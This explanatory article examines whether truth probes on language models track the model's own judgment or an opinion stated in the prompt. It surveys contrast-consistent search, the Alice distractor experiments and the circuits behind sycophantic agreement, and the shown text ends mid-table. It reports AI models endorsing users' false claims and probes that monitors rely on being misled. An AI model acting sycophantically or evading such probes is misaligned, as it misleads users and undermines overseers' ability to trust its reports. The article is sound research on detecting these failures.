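# Do truth probes read what a language model believes or what the user asserts?

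## What is a truth direction, and what else could look like one?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as input and estimates whether the model holds a statement to be true. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answers don't always reflect the information inside it. A model may repeat a common misconception, or agree with a claim it would have rejected if the user hadn't asserted it. A probe that tracked the model's own judgment would reveal these mismatches. But a prompt often contains someone's opinion as well as a question. A probe may respond to that opinion, or to the model's agreement with it, and still score well on the tests used to check that it responds to truth.

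### Activations, probes and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes an activation for each token, which is a vector of several thousand numbers. Truth probes usually take their activations from the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant *b* and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

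p(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, and *w* is a vector of weights with as many entries as *h*, so it defines a direction in the space of activations. The probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. If true statements lie towards one end and false statements towards the other, *w* is a truth direction.

Logistic regression finds *w* by adjusting the weights until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The difference-of-means method needs no such fitting. The researcher averages the activations of the true statements, averages the activations of the false ones, and subtracts:

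θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

Both procedures find a direction that separates two sets of examples that the researcher supplies, and neither refers to truth as such.

A probe's accuracy depends on where the researcher sets the cut-off between "true" and "false". Many studies avoid that choice by reporting AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 2, 1 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and −1. Pairing each true statement with each false one gives six pairs, and the true statement scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance level. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones, so it has picked up something systematic that is inversely related to the label.

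### From latent knowledge to truth directions

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) proposes a way to read a model's knowledge from its internal computation and warns that it could fail. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks plans whose predicted footage looks good to humans. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage looks fine even though the diamond is gone. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the footage. The proposal is to train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans would train the reporter on easy scenes, where they can be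 sure of the answer, in the hope that its answers would stay truthful on hard ones.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's own representation of the scene into answers. A *human simulator* predicts what a human would conclude from the same footage. The two give identical answers on every scene that the human labels correctly, so their training loss on those scenes is the same, and Christiano and colleagues saw no guarantee that training would find the translator. Labelling errors favour the simulator, because it reproduces the human's mistakes and therefore fits the labels better. This was a theoretical argument about a hypothetical system, but it applies to probes with little change, because a truth probe is a very simple reporter.

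A year later, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without human labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, two copies of the prompt that differ only in the answer appended. It then searches for a direction along which the two copies receive opposite and confident scores. The resulting probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs. When they tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the kind of result we would want from a probe that reads what a model knows apart from what it says.

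Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used 6,084 sentences labeled true or false to train and test a classifier. The classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe, so it yields no single direction. The sentences covered six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and they tested the classifier on each topic after training it on the other five. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. On OPT-6.7b, a 32-layer model from Facebook, accuracy averaged 71% at the 20th layer and 64% at the last, where the activations mainly serve to produce the next token.

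Marks and Tegmark (2023) popularized the difference of means in *The Geometry of Truth*. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models and simple statements built from templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). To decide where to read the activations, they ran a model on a false statement that Chicago is in Canada and on a true one that Toronto is. They then copied activations from the true run into the false run, one position and one layer at a time. Copying the activations at the end of the statement, including its full stop, shifted the model's verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", so they took those activations to represent whether the whole statement is true.

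Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons between numbers, and in the two larger models these probes separated true from false Spanish-English translations with over 95% accuracy. They also added probe directions to the activations of false translation statements while the model ran. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations moved the model's verdict 85% of the way from its verdict on false statements to its verdict on true ones. A logistic-regression direction from the same data moved it only 33% of the way, although the two kinds of probe classify about equally well.

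Later work has studied more kinds of truth but has not settled how unified they are. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026) trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements, and found that a probe trained on any one kind transfers well to the others. They argue that broad and narrow truth directions coexist in the same model.

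### Features that travel with truth

A direction that separates true from false sentences may track any feature that differs between the two groups. As an early example, Marks and Tegmark cite Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe could fail this way if it tracked how closely the terms in a statement are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so such a probe would correctly label "Beijing is in China" as true, but it would also label "Beijing is not in China" as true. Adding negated statements to the training data breaks the correlation between association and truth, and it improved transfer in Marks and Tegmark's experiments.

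Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were detecting plausibility. True sentences are often more probable text, but among negated statements about cities, truth and probability correlate at −0.63. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets with a negative correlation like this, so plausibility alone cannot explain how well the truth probes did. The experiments left other explanations open. The statements were all uncontroversial, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot tell "true" from "commonly believed". The statements also had no speaker who endorsed or denied them, so the experiments could not show whether a truth direction would follow the facts or the speaker.

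There is some reason to expect a language model to track both what is true and what the user believes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows in a one-layer toy model how a truth direction can arise from the training text. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model that separates true from false predicts the next words better. Much the same argument applies to opinions. A person who has just said that Sydney is Australia's capital will probably go on as if it were, so representing that person's belief helps a model predict what they say next, whatever the model represents about Australia. The 2021 worry then takes a more mundane form. A human simulator has to infer what a human would think, but a probe that follows the user has less to infer because the user's opinion is already in the prompt.

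### Sycophantic agreement

When a user's opinion is false, models often agree with it anyway. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) follow Cotra (2021) and Perez and colleagues (2022) in defining sycophancy as a model's seeking human approval in unwanted ways. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues measured each assistant's accuracy on factual questions, first with the question alone and then with an added sentence in which the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by up to 27%, with LLaMA 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least.

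"Unwanted" and "seeking approval" are hard to measure, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers have tried to measure sycophancy. Sycophantic agreement is narrower and purely behavioural. It occurs when a model endorses a user's wrong claim but answers correctly when no one states an opinion. In a closely related test reported in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models reversed initially correct judgments at rates from 13% to 27.5% when users asserted false counter-claims. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so in 18% of trials. Newer models varied widely on the broader, multi-turn test in *FIGS* (2026), where Gemini 3.8 Flash had 81 severe failures in 390 samples and GPT-6 Astra had 12.

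### Four labels for one claim

To tell what a probe has learned, we have to separate four facts about a claim: whether it is true, whether the user endorses it (the user stance), whether the model's baseline answer agrees with it, and whether the model's final answer agrees with it. The baseline answer is the model's answer to the same question when the prompt contains no opinion. For example, suppose the question is what Australia's capital is, and the model's baseline answer is Canberra, which is correct. Each row of the table is about the claim the user makes.

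| User says | Model finally answers | Claim true? | User endorses it? | Baseline answer endorses it? | Final answer endorses it? | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes | yes | yes | genuine agreement |
| Canberra | Sydney | yes | yes | yes | no | mistaken disagreement |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | yes | no | yes | sycophantic agreement |
| Sydney | Canberra | no | yes | no | no | correction |

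The competing claim takes the opposite value in all four columns. For example, in the exchange that ends in sycophantic agreement, "Canberra" is true and matches the baseline answer, but it doesn't match the user's claim or the final answer.

In genuine agreement, all four labels match for both claims, so a training set that contains only such exchanges cannot show which label a probe has learned (the statistical term is aliasing). In sycophantic agreement, truth matches the baseline answer and user stance matches the final answer, but the two pairs differ. In a correction, only user stance differs from the other three labels, and in mistaken disagreement, only the final answer does.

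No row separates truth from the baseline answer, because doing so requires questions that the model gets wrong unprompted. If its baseline answer were Sydney and the user also said Sydney, their agreement would be a shared error, not sycophancy. If the user said Canberra and the model switched, it would move from wrong to right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls this change "progressive" sycophancy and the opposite change, from right to wrong, "regressive".

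A hypothetical example with plausible numbers shows how easily a probe that tracks something else can look like a truth probe. Suppose that a model's baseline answers are all correct and that users are right in 900 of 1,000 exchanges. The model agrees with the user in all 900, and in the other 100 it corrects the user 80 times and defers 20 times. A probe that responded only to the user's stance would classify 90% of the claims correctly as true or false, with an AUROC of 0.90. A probe that responded only to the model's final answer would classify 98% correctly. On the 100 exchanges with mistaken users, the stance probe's AUROC would drop to 0, because it would rank every false claim above every true one, and the final-answer probe's would drop to 0.80. On the 20 exchanges in which the model defers, both would have an AUROC of 0.

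### Belief as a working definition

Probing experiments can proceed without settling the disputed question of whether a language model believes anything, but they do need a reference point. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, use "knowledge" as shorthand for real-world information encoded in a model's weights, and they note that no ground truth exists for what a model knows. The model's baseline answer serves as a stand-in because anyone with access to the model can measure it. Ying and colleagues, for example, ask a model science questions without any context and treat its answers as its "true belief". They then repeat each question with the biography of a user who claims expertise and states an answer. They count the model's reply as sycophantic only if it changes towards the user's answer, since agreement alone may just mean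 that both are right.

The stand-in leaves out how firmly the model holds its answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure firmness as the lead of the model's own answer over the user's claim on the bare question:

gap = log p(own answer) − log p(user's claim)

The user's claim shrinks this lead by some amount, the push, and the model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Say the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.1, a lead of about 2.1. A push of 1.5 leaves Canberra ahead. On a question where the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the lead is about 0.5, and the same push overturns the answer. If we recorded only the baseline answer, both cases would count as the same kind of "belief". One model may also defer less often than another merely because it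 starts with larger leads.

Treating a model's baseline answer as its belief also defines belief by an output, when probes were supposed to detect what outputs may not show. If a model answers a neutral question with a popular misconception even though its weights encode the correct fact, this definition counts the misconception as its belief.

The definition of sycophantic agreement also covers cases where the model's own estimate has changed. A user's word is some evidence, and Sharma and colleagues call it "a nuanced question" how far a model should update on it. If a user claims a doctorate and gives a wrong answer, a model may repeat that answer because its estimate has shifted, or it may go along with the user while its estimate stays the same. The final answer looks the same in both cases, but the output of a probe that tracked the model's estimate would change only in the first, while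 the output of a probe that tracked user stance would change in both.

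## Why do probes trained without labels pick up an opinion stated in the prompt?

A probe trained on human labels can learn human mistakes, so contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies instead on a logical property of truth: a statement and its negation can't both be true. Other features in a language model also have this property, including agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt. A search for the property can therefore find that agreement instead of truth.

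### How contrast-consistent search works

For example, a researcher might give a model a film review and ask whether its sentiment is positive or negative. In the contrast pair, one copy of the prompt, x⁺, ends with "positive", and the other, x⁻, ends with "negative". Exactly one copy ends with the right answer, but the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher runs the model on both copies and records the activation at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

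These activations differ in an obvious way that has nothing to do with the review, since the last word differs. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two groups separately. They average the activations of all the copies that end with "positive" and subtract this average, μ⁺, from each of them. They do the same for the copies that end with "negative", using their average, μ⁻:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺

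φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

The subtraction removes whatever all the copies in a group share. Without it, a probe could output 1 when the last word is "positive" and 0 when it is "negative". Its two scores would be opposite and confident on every pair, but it would classify every review as positive.

The probe itself is linear, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b). Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

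consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the loss also includes a confidence term, which is small only if at least one score is close to 0. Two scores of 0.5 give a total loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

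To classify a review, the researcher averages the two estimates that the answer is "positive":

p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

With scores of 0.9 and 0.2 this comes to 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the classifier answers "positive".

A probe that gives 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one has zero loss, as does a probe that does the opposite, so training doesn't determine whether an output of 1 means right or wrong. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues try both readings and keep the one with the higher accuracy. The lowest possible accuracy on a test set is therefore 50%, and a probe that is always wrong scores 100%.

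They expected the search to find truth because they thought few other features in a model would satisfy both conditions. Their own results gave some reason to doubt that the conditions contributed much to the method's accuracy. In a simpler variant, they subtracted the two normalised activations in each pair and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. This variant has neither a consistency term nor a confidence term, yet it averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

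### Any yes-no feature can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the two conditions don't single out truth. Let *h* be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might assign 1 to reviews with an odd number of words and 0 to the rest. Now define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Its loss and its verdict follow by substitution:

consistency = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

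confidence = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

p̃(q) = ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

Both terms in the loss are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero. This probe reaches zero, yet it classifies a review as positive if its word count is odd.

A second theorem shows that any probe with scores between 0 and 1 can be made to match any target rule without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's verdict differs from the rule, both of its scores are replaced by 1 minus the score. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which moves the averaged verdict from 0.85 to 0.15 and leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The original confidence term would change, because it counts only scores near 0 as confident. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetric version that also counts scores near 1, so the total loss stays the same.

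The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can express them. To classify reviews by word count, a linear probe would need a direction in the activations that depends on both the parity of the word count and the last word, and there is little reason to expect a model to have one. The logistic function also never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a real probe only approaches zero loss. Training can arrive at different expressible probes depending on the prompt, the optimiser and the model. Low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe reads truth, and only experiments can show what it reads.

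### Planted words and planted opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, Google's T5-11B, and T5-11B's instruction-tuned version, T5-FLAN-XXL. They compared a default prompt with a modified one and trained three label-free classifiers on each: CCS, PCA, and k-means, which sorts the differences between paired activations into two clusters. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had run CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

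In the first experiment, they added "Banana" to the end of half the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the other half, at random. Both copies in a contrast pair received the same word. All three methods had classified sentiment well with the default prompts, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. On Chinchilla, PCA and k-means now separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. On a topic-classification dataset, however, PCA and k-means still found the right answer in Chinchilla, because it accounted for more of the variation in the activations than the added words did.

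The second experiment uses a more realistic distraction, an opinion. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and adds that everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. It then gives a review, a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the question "What do you think?" The reply that follows is "I think it is positive" in one copy of the prompt and "I think it is negative" in the other. Farquhar and colleagues assigned Alice's opinions at random, so a probe that tracked them would classify only about half of the reviews correctly.

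On Chinchilla, all three methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly on the reviews themselves. CCS varied little between seeds, whereas it had varied a lot with the random words. Probes at other layers of Chinchilla had the same problem, and results on the other datasets were mostly similar.

The activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the activations along their three main directions, the points fell into two large groups according to Alice's opinion, and each group divided again by sentiment. Logistic regression with sentiment labels still worked well, although they scored it on its own training data. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the experiment on the smaller Mistral-7B with separate training and test prompts, and logistic regression reached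 85%. The label-free methods tended to pick up the larger split, by Alice's opinion, instead.

One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to redirect the probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but not on T5-FLAN-XXL. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of mentions from zero to seven, adding sentences such as "She says it's clearly positive". At five mentions, the probes on T5-FLAN-XXL mostly followed Alice too, though CCS still varied from seed to seed. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning made this model more robust. The comparison with T5-11B supports this, since the two models differ only in instruction tuning, but it covers just one pair of models.

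Alice is a third party, not the user, though the prompt puts some pressure on the model by saying that everyone copies her. The experiment separates her opinion from the truth, but it doesn't measure whether the model agrees with her. Farquhar and colleagues supplied both answers and scored only the probes, so their results don't show what Chinchilla would have answered before or after Alice's opinion was added to the prompt.

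In another experiment, Alice shows a habit instead of stating an opinion. The task is to choose which of two topics a short text is about, and three worked examples show how Alice answers. In the modified prompt, she answers correctly except when the topic is a company, which the prompt says she avoids choosing because she is an anti-capitalist. The prompt ends with a text she hasn't yet answered, and the contrast pair completes "Alice says" with each of the two choices. Half of the texts were about companies, and Farquhar and colleagues used only the other half to decide which end of a probe's direction stood for truth. A probe that had learned Alice's habit would therefore be right on the other topics and wrong on companies.

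Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla showed this pattern, and they differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic for company texts. On T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy stayed high on both company texts and the others.

The wording of this prompt makes the result harder to interpret. The completed sentence reports what Alice says, so if she always avoids the company answer, a sentence that has her giving the wrong answer is true. A probe that read the truth of the whole sentence would therefore also track Alice's opinion. Those probes count as failures only if they were meant to identify the text's topic.

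Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect on three smaller models. On Mistral-7B, nearly all of their CCS probes classified company texts correctly, and none followed Alice. But the accuracy of the model's own answers on company texts fell from 96% to 39% when the prompt described Alice's habit. Accuracy on the other topics also fell, from 98% to 62%, so the prompt caused some general confusion. Still, 39% is well below chance on a two-way choice, which suggests that the model was often answering as Alice would. In this case the label-free probes worked as their designers had hoped, tracking the facts even when the model's output followed a speaker.

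Laurito and colleagues think model size most likely explains the difference from Chinchilla, since Alice's habit was not a prominent feature of Mistral's activations. But Mistral must have represented the habit in some form by the time it produced its answers. The result depended on which feature dominated at the layer they probed.

### Alice's opinion or two matching words

The results with stated opinions are puzzling because Alice's opinion is the same in both copies of a contrast pair. A probe that detected only whether she said "positive" would give both copies the same score, and the loss penalizes equal scores. Two scores of 1 produce a consistency term of 1, and no pair of equal scores brings the total loss below 0.2. PCA couldn't use such a feature either, because subtracting one copy's activation from the other's cancels it. The probes must have found something that differs between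 the copies.

Each prompt contains the word "positive" or "negative" in two places, first in Alice's opinion and again at the end. Farquhar and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the probe may only detect whether the two words are the same. The table shows the four possible prompts for a positive review.

| Alice's word | Last word | Is the last word correct? | Does it match Alice's word? |
|---|---|---|---|
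| positive | positive | yes | yes |
| positive | negative | no | no |
| negative | positive | yes | no |
| negative | negative | no | yes |

The first two rows form one contrast pair and the last two form another. Within each pair, changing the last word flips both correctness and matching. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. When Alice says "positive", p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0, so the averaged verdict is "positive". When she says "negative", the scores swap and the verdict becomes "negative". The loss is zero in both cases, and the classifier reproduces Alice's opinion on every review, even though the probe only compares two words. This is the probe from the first theorem, with Alice's opinion as *h*.

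Normalisation preserves the difference between copies whose last word matches Alice's and copies whose last word doesn't. Among the copies that end with "positive", Alice's word is the same in half and different in half. The group's average therefore lies midway between match and mismatch, and subtracting it leaves the two on opposite sides of zero. The difference between correct and incorrect last words also remains, because half of the reviews are positive. Normalisation removes only the information about which word comes last, since that is constant within the group.

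Two features now satisfy the conditions, and the one that varies more has the advantage. Laurito and colleagues show why with a short calculation. Let X and Y be the positions of the two normalised activations along some direction. Their averages are zero, so the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which lets the probe give confident scores. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which makes the scores consistent. Directions that suit CCS therefore tend to be directions of high variance, and PCA looks for those directly. This fits another result from Farquhar and colleagues: CCS and PCA agreed with each other more often than two independent classifiers of the same accuracy would.

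Explaining the effect of the random words takes an extra step, because neither "Banana" nor "Shed" matches the answer. Laurito and colleagues suggest that a model may represent a combination of two features along its own direction. One such combination would be present when the answer is "positive" and the added word is "Banana", or when the answer is "negative" and the added word is "Shed". This combination differs between the copies and survives normalisation, so a probe that picks it up classifies the added word. They treat this as an assumption, with some support from earlier observations that models represent such combinations.

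A third possible explanation for the Alice results is that the probe registers whether the last word was the one the model expected. The prompt says that everyone copies Alice's answers, so a model might expect her word to come next, and would then give it as its own answer. But Laurito and colleagues found that Phi-3 answered 92% of the film-review questions correctly with Alice's opinion in the prompt and 93% without any opinion. Her opinions were random, so if Phi-3 had copied them, it would have been right only about half the time. A probe on Phi-3 that tracked Alice's opinion therefore couldn't have done so by reading the model's expected answer.

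Under any of these explanations, the probe fails as a truth detector on these prompts. But only a feature that tracks Alice's opinion itself would show that the model represents what another speaker believes. The experiment with her habit favours such a feature, because the prompt contains no earlier answer about the final text to match. However, the evidence comes from about half of the CCS probes on one model, and it is unclear whether the sentence is about the text or about Alice. A cleaner test would describe a speaker's view in words that don't appear in the answer.

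### Listing the rivals or removing them

One response is to accept that a method like CCS may find several truth-like features. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns has argued that there would be few of them, so a researcher could list them all and identify the one that represents the model's knowledge. If the list contained only correctness and agreement with Alice, a researcher who knew the right answer could tell them apart using a single review that Alice misjudges.

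Farquhar and colleagues expect many features to pass the probe's logical tests. Language models can represent many features, and representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps them predict text from the internet. More tests might not narrow these down, because a simulated person's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. They also cite work by Roger, who constructed several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. Neither side bases its case on a count of these features in a real model. In a conversation with a user, though, the number of features may matter less than which one dominates, because a single strong competing feature is enough to lead the search to the wrong one.

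Laurito and colleagues instead tried to remove the rival feature before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. Features that differ between the copies, such as correctness and matching, should largely cancel in this average, while features the copies share, such as Alice's opinion, remain. A clustering algorithm then groups the averages, ideally into one cluster where Alice said "positive" and one where she said "negative".

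The method then normalises each cluster separately. In the cluster where Alice said "positive", every copy that ends with "positive" matches her word. This match is constant, so subtracting the cluster's average removes it. Correctness still varies within the cluster, because Alice is right about some reviews and wrong about others.

On Mistral-7B, the new method raised the average accuracy of CCS on the Alice prompts from 56% to 77%, but barely changed that of the PCA variant, which went from 68% to 69%. The gains were larger with random words, from 53% to 77% for CCS and from 51% to 81% for the PCA variant. The test prompts went through only the original normalisation, so the improvement came from a better direction and did not depend on clustering the test data. On Phi-2, however, the new method did worse than the old one.

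These results also suggest that Alice's influence varies a good deal between models. Laurito and colleagues found that most ordinary CCS probes on Mistral fell to around chance on sentiment, but only a few followed Alice's opinion. Many of the others may have tracked neither sentiment nor her opinion. On the remaining models, her opinion often distracted the probes, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

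Cluster normalisation works best when the speaker's opinion is unrelated to the truth, as Alice's was by design, but users are often right. Suppose a speaker is right 90% of the time. Within each cluster, the last word of the "positive" copies would be correct either 90% or 10% of the time, depending on what the speaker said. With correct words scored as 1 and incorrect ones as 0, the variance within each cluster would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 in a balanced set. Normalising by cluster would remove the match with the speaker's word, but also nearly two thirds of the variation that helps a label-free method find the truth. If the speaker were always right, it would remove all of that variation. The method also assumes that the average of the two activations carries no information about the right answer, which Laurito and colleagues say needs more study.

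Cluster normalisation also does not resolve whose knowledge a probe has found, as the researchers acknowledge. To test this, they asked Mistral to judge claims that included many common misconceptions, using prompts adapted from an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. With the plain prompt, CCS was 66% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 73% when the prompt included an instruction to read each claim literally and avoid common myths, and to 76% when the prompt said this instruction had been given to a Professor Smith. The PCA variant went from 66% to 79% with either addition. Cluster normalisation changed these figures by at most one percentage point.

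Logistic regression, which is trained with labels, scored 81% with all three prompts, so the information needed to judge the claims was about equally available to it whichever prompt the model received. The instruction seems to have made that information more prominent, and a label-free method depends on prominence. A prompt that improves accuracy on known answers may bring out the model's own judgment or its idea of what a careful professor would say. The method can't show which, so the researcher has to decide.

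### Tests on newer models

Researchers have continued to develop label-free methods. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, report an algorithm that performs competitively with training on human labels in tests on common misconceptions, mathematics and helpfulness. But good results on standard datasets don't show how a method would perform when a prominent feature conflicts with the truth.

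Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They took correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems and made versions of the dataset that each added a feature unrelated to correctness, either sycophancy, punctuation or grammatical tense. The methods they tested included CCS, PCA and several prompting techniques. Performance fell when the added feature was prominent enough, and sycophancy was the most prominent of the three.

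They found similar failures with features that nobody had planted. On a dataset of political claims, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even though the prompt clearly asked about truth. In another test, on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, they mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgments. A truth detector should give the value judgments intermediate scores, but some of the label-free methods learned to tell mathematics from politics.

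Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combines the scores of several probes, such as those along different principal components. This avoided the error on the political claims but not on a dataset of online comments, where the methods picked up toxicity. The other adds labelled examples from an easy task, comparing numbers, to the CCS training. Both remedies helped in some cases, but no method was reliable across all of their tests. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, but the tests with added features, including sycophancy, used only the 8-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell from them how well the methods would work on the largest models of 2026.

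In all these experiments the researchers had the correct answers, so they could tell when a probe had found something else. Label-free methods are most useful when no one has the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure in such cases could stay hidden until it caused serious harm. A CCS probe that had learned to track a speaker's opinion would still have a low loss and give confident answers.

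## Where does a model hold the user's opinion, and is it separate from the answer?

The Alice experiments show that an opinion in the prompt can dominate a model's activations, but not how that opinion gets into the model's answer. If a model held the opinion and the answer in different places, a researcher could choose which to probe. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for this separation in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

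### Attention heads, the logit lens and patching

An attention head is a component that moves information from one token to another. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in these experiments, has 1,024 of them across 32 layers. For each token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors computed from that token and the ones before it. The more closely a token's key matches the query, the more the head draws on that token's activation when it writes to the residual stream. A head can't draw on later tokens, so a token's activation never depends on the text after it.

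The logit lens shows which token a model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. A model normally turns its last activation into next-token probabilities by normalising it and multiplying it by an output matrix *W*. The logit lens applies the same step to the activation *h* at an earlier layer *l*:

p(l) = softmax(W · Norm(h(l)))

This reveals an answer only once the model has represented it as a next-token prediction. It misses information that later layers will use in some other form.

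Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. The researcher copies the activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. Marks and Tegmark used this method on their statements about Chicago and Toronto.

### Three versions of each question

Chen and colleagues took four-choice science questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, and wrote three prompts for each. The plain prompt contains only the question and an instruction to answer. The opinion prompt adds a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", which always names a wrong choice. The label-swapped prompt has no opinion but swaps the letters of the correct choice and a wrong one.

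In one example, the correct answer is helium, labelled D, and the user says it is B, hydrogen. Adding the user's opinion makes the model switch from D to B, which is wrong. Swapping the labels instead also makes it switch from D to B, but this is right because B now stands for helium. The output changes in the same way in both cases, so any difference between them inside the model should come from the opinion.

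To measure the effect of a patch, Chen and colleagues used logits, the scores that tokens receive before the model converts them into probabilities. They took the plain answer's lead over the new answer:

Δ = logit(plain answer) − logit(new answer)

They then calculated how much of the original lead a patch from the plain run restores in the target run, which is the run with the opinion or the swapped labels:

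normalised logit difference = (Δ(patched) − Δ(target)) / (Δ(plain) − Δ(target))

Suppose D leads B by 4 in the plain run and trails it by 2 in the opinion run. If D leads by 1 after the patch, the score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the gap between D and B, and 1 means it restored D's lead from the plain run.

They first patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. In Llama, patching from the plain run into the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. The logit lens also shows a change at this point, with all four letters staying near 25% until layer 16 and one then becoming more likely than the others. The model therefore seems to retrieve its answer from layer 17 onwards.

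Patching into the opinion run began to restore the original answer earlier, at about layer 12. By then the last token already holds information that pushes the model towards the user's answer, although it doesn't yet hold an answer. Later layers could still read the user's sentence after the patch, so the recovery also suggests that much of that reading has happened by this point.

### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

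Chen and colleagues then patched one attention head at a time. From layer 17 onwards, the heads that mattered for swapped labels also mattered for opinions, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two effects. They call the strongest of these answer retrieval heads. Before layer 17, some heads had a strong effect only when the prompt contained an opinion, and the correlation was just 0.26. They call these opinion heads. Patching only the four strongest cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. (The share starts at 100% because the analysis included only questions on which the opinion had changed the model's answer.)

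They also trained probes on each head's output to classify which letter was correct and which letter the user gave as their opinion. For the plain prompts, the second label was the letter the user would give in the matching opinion prompt.

| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B | Plain prompt | Opinion prompt |
|---|---|---|
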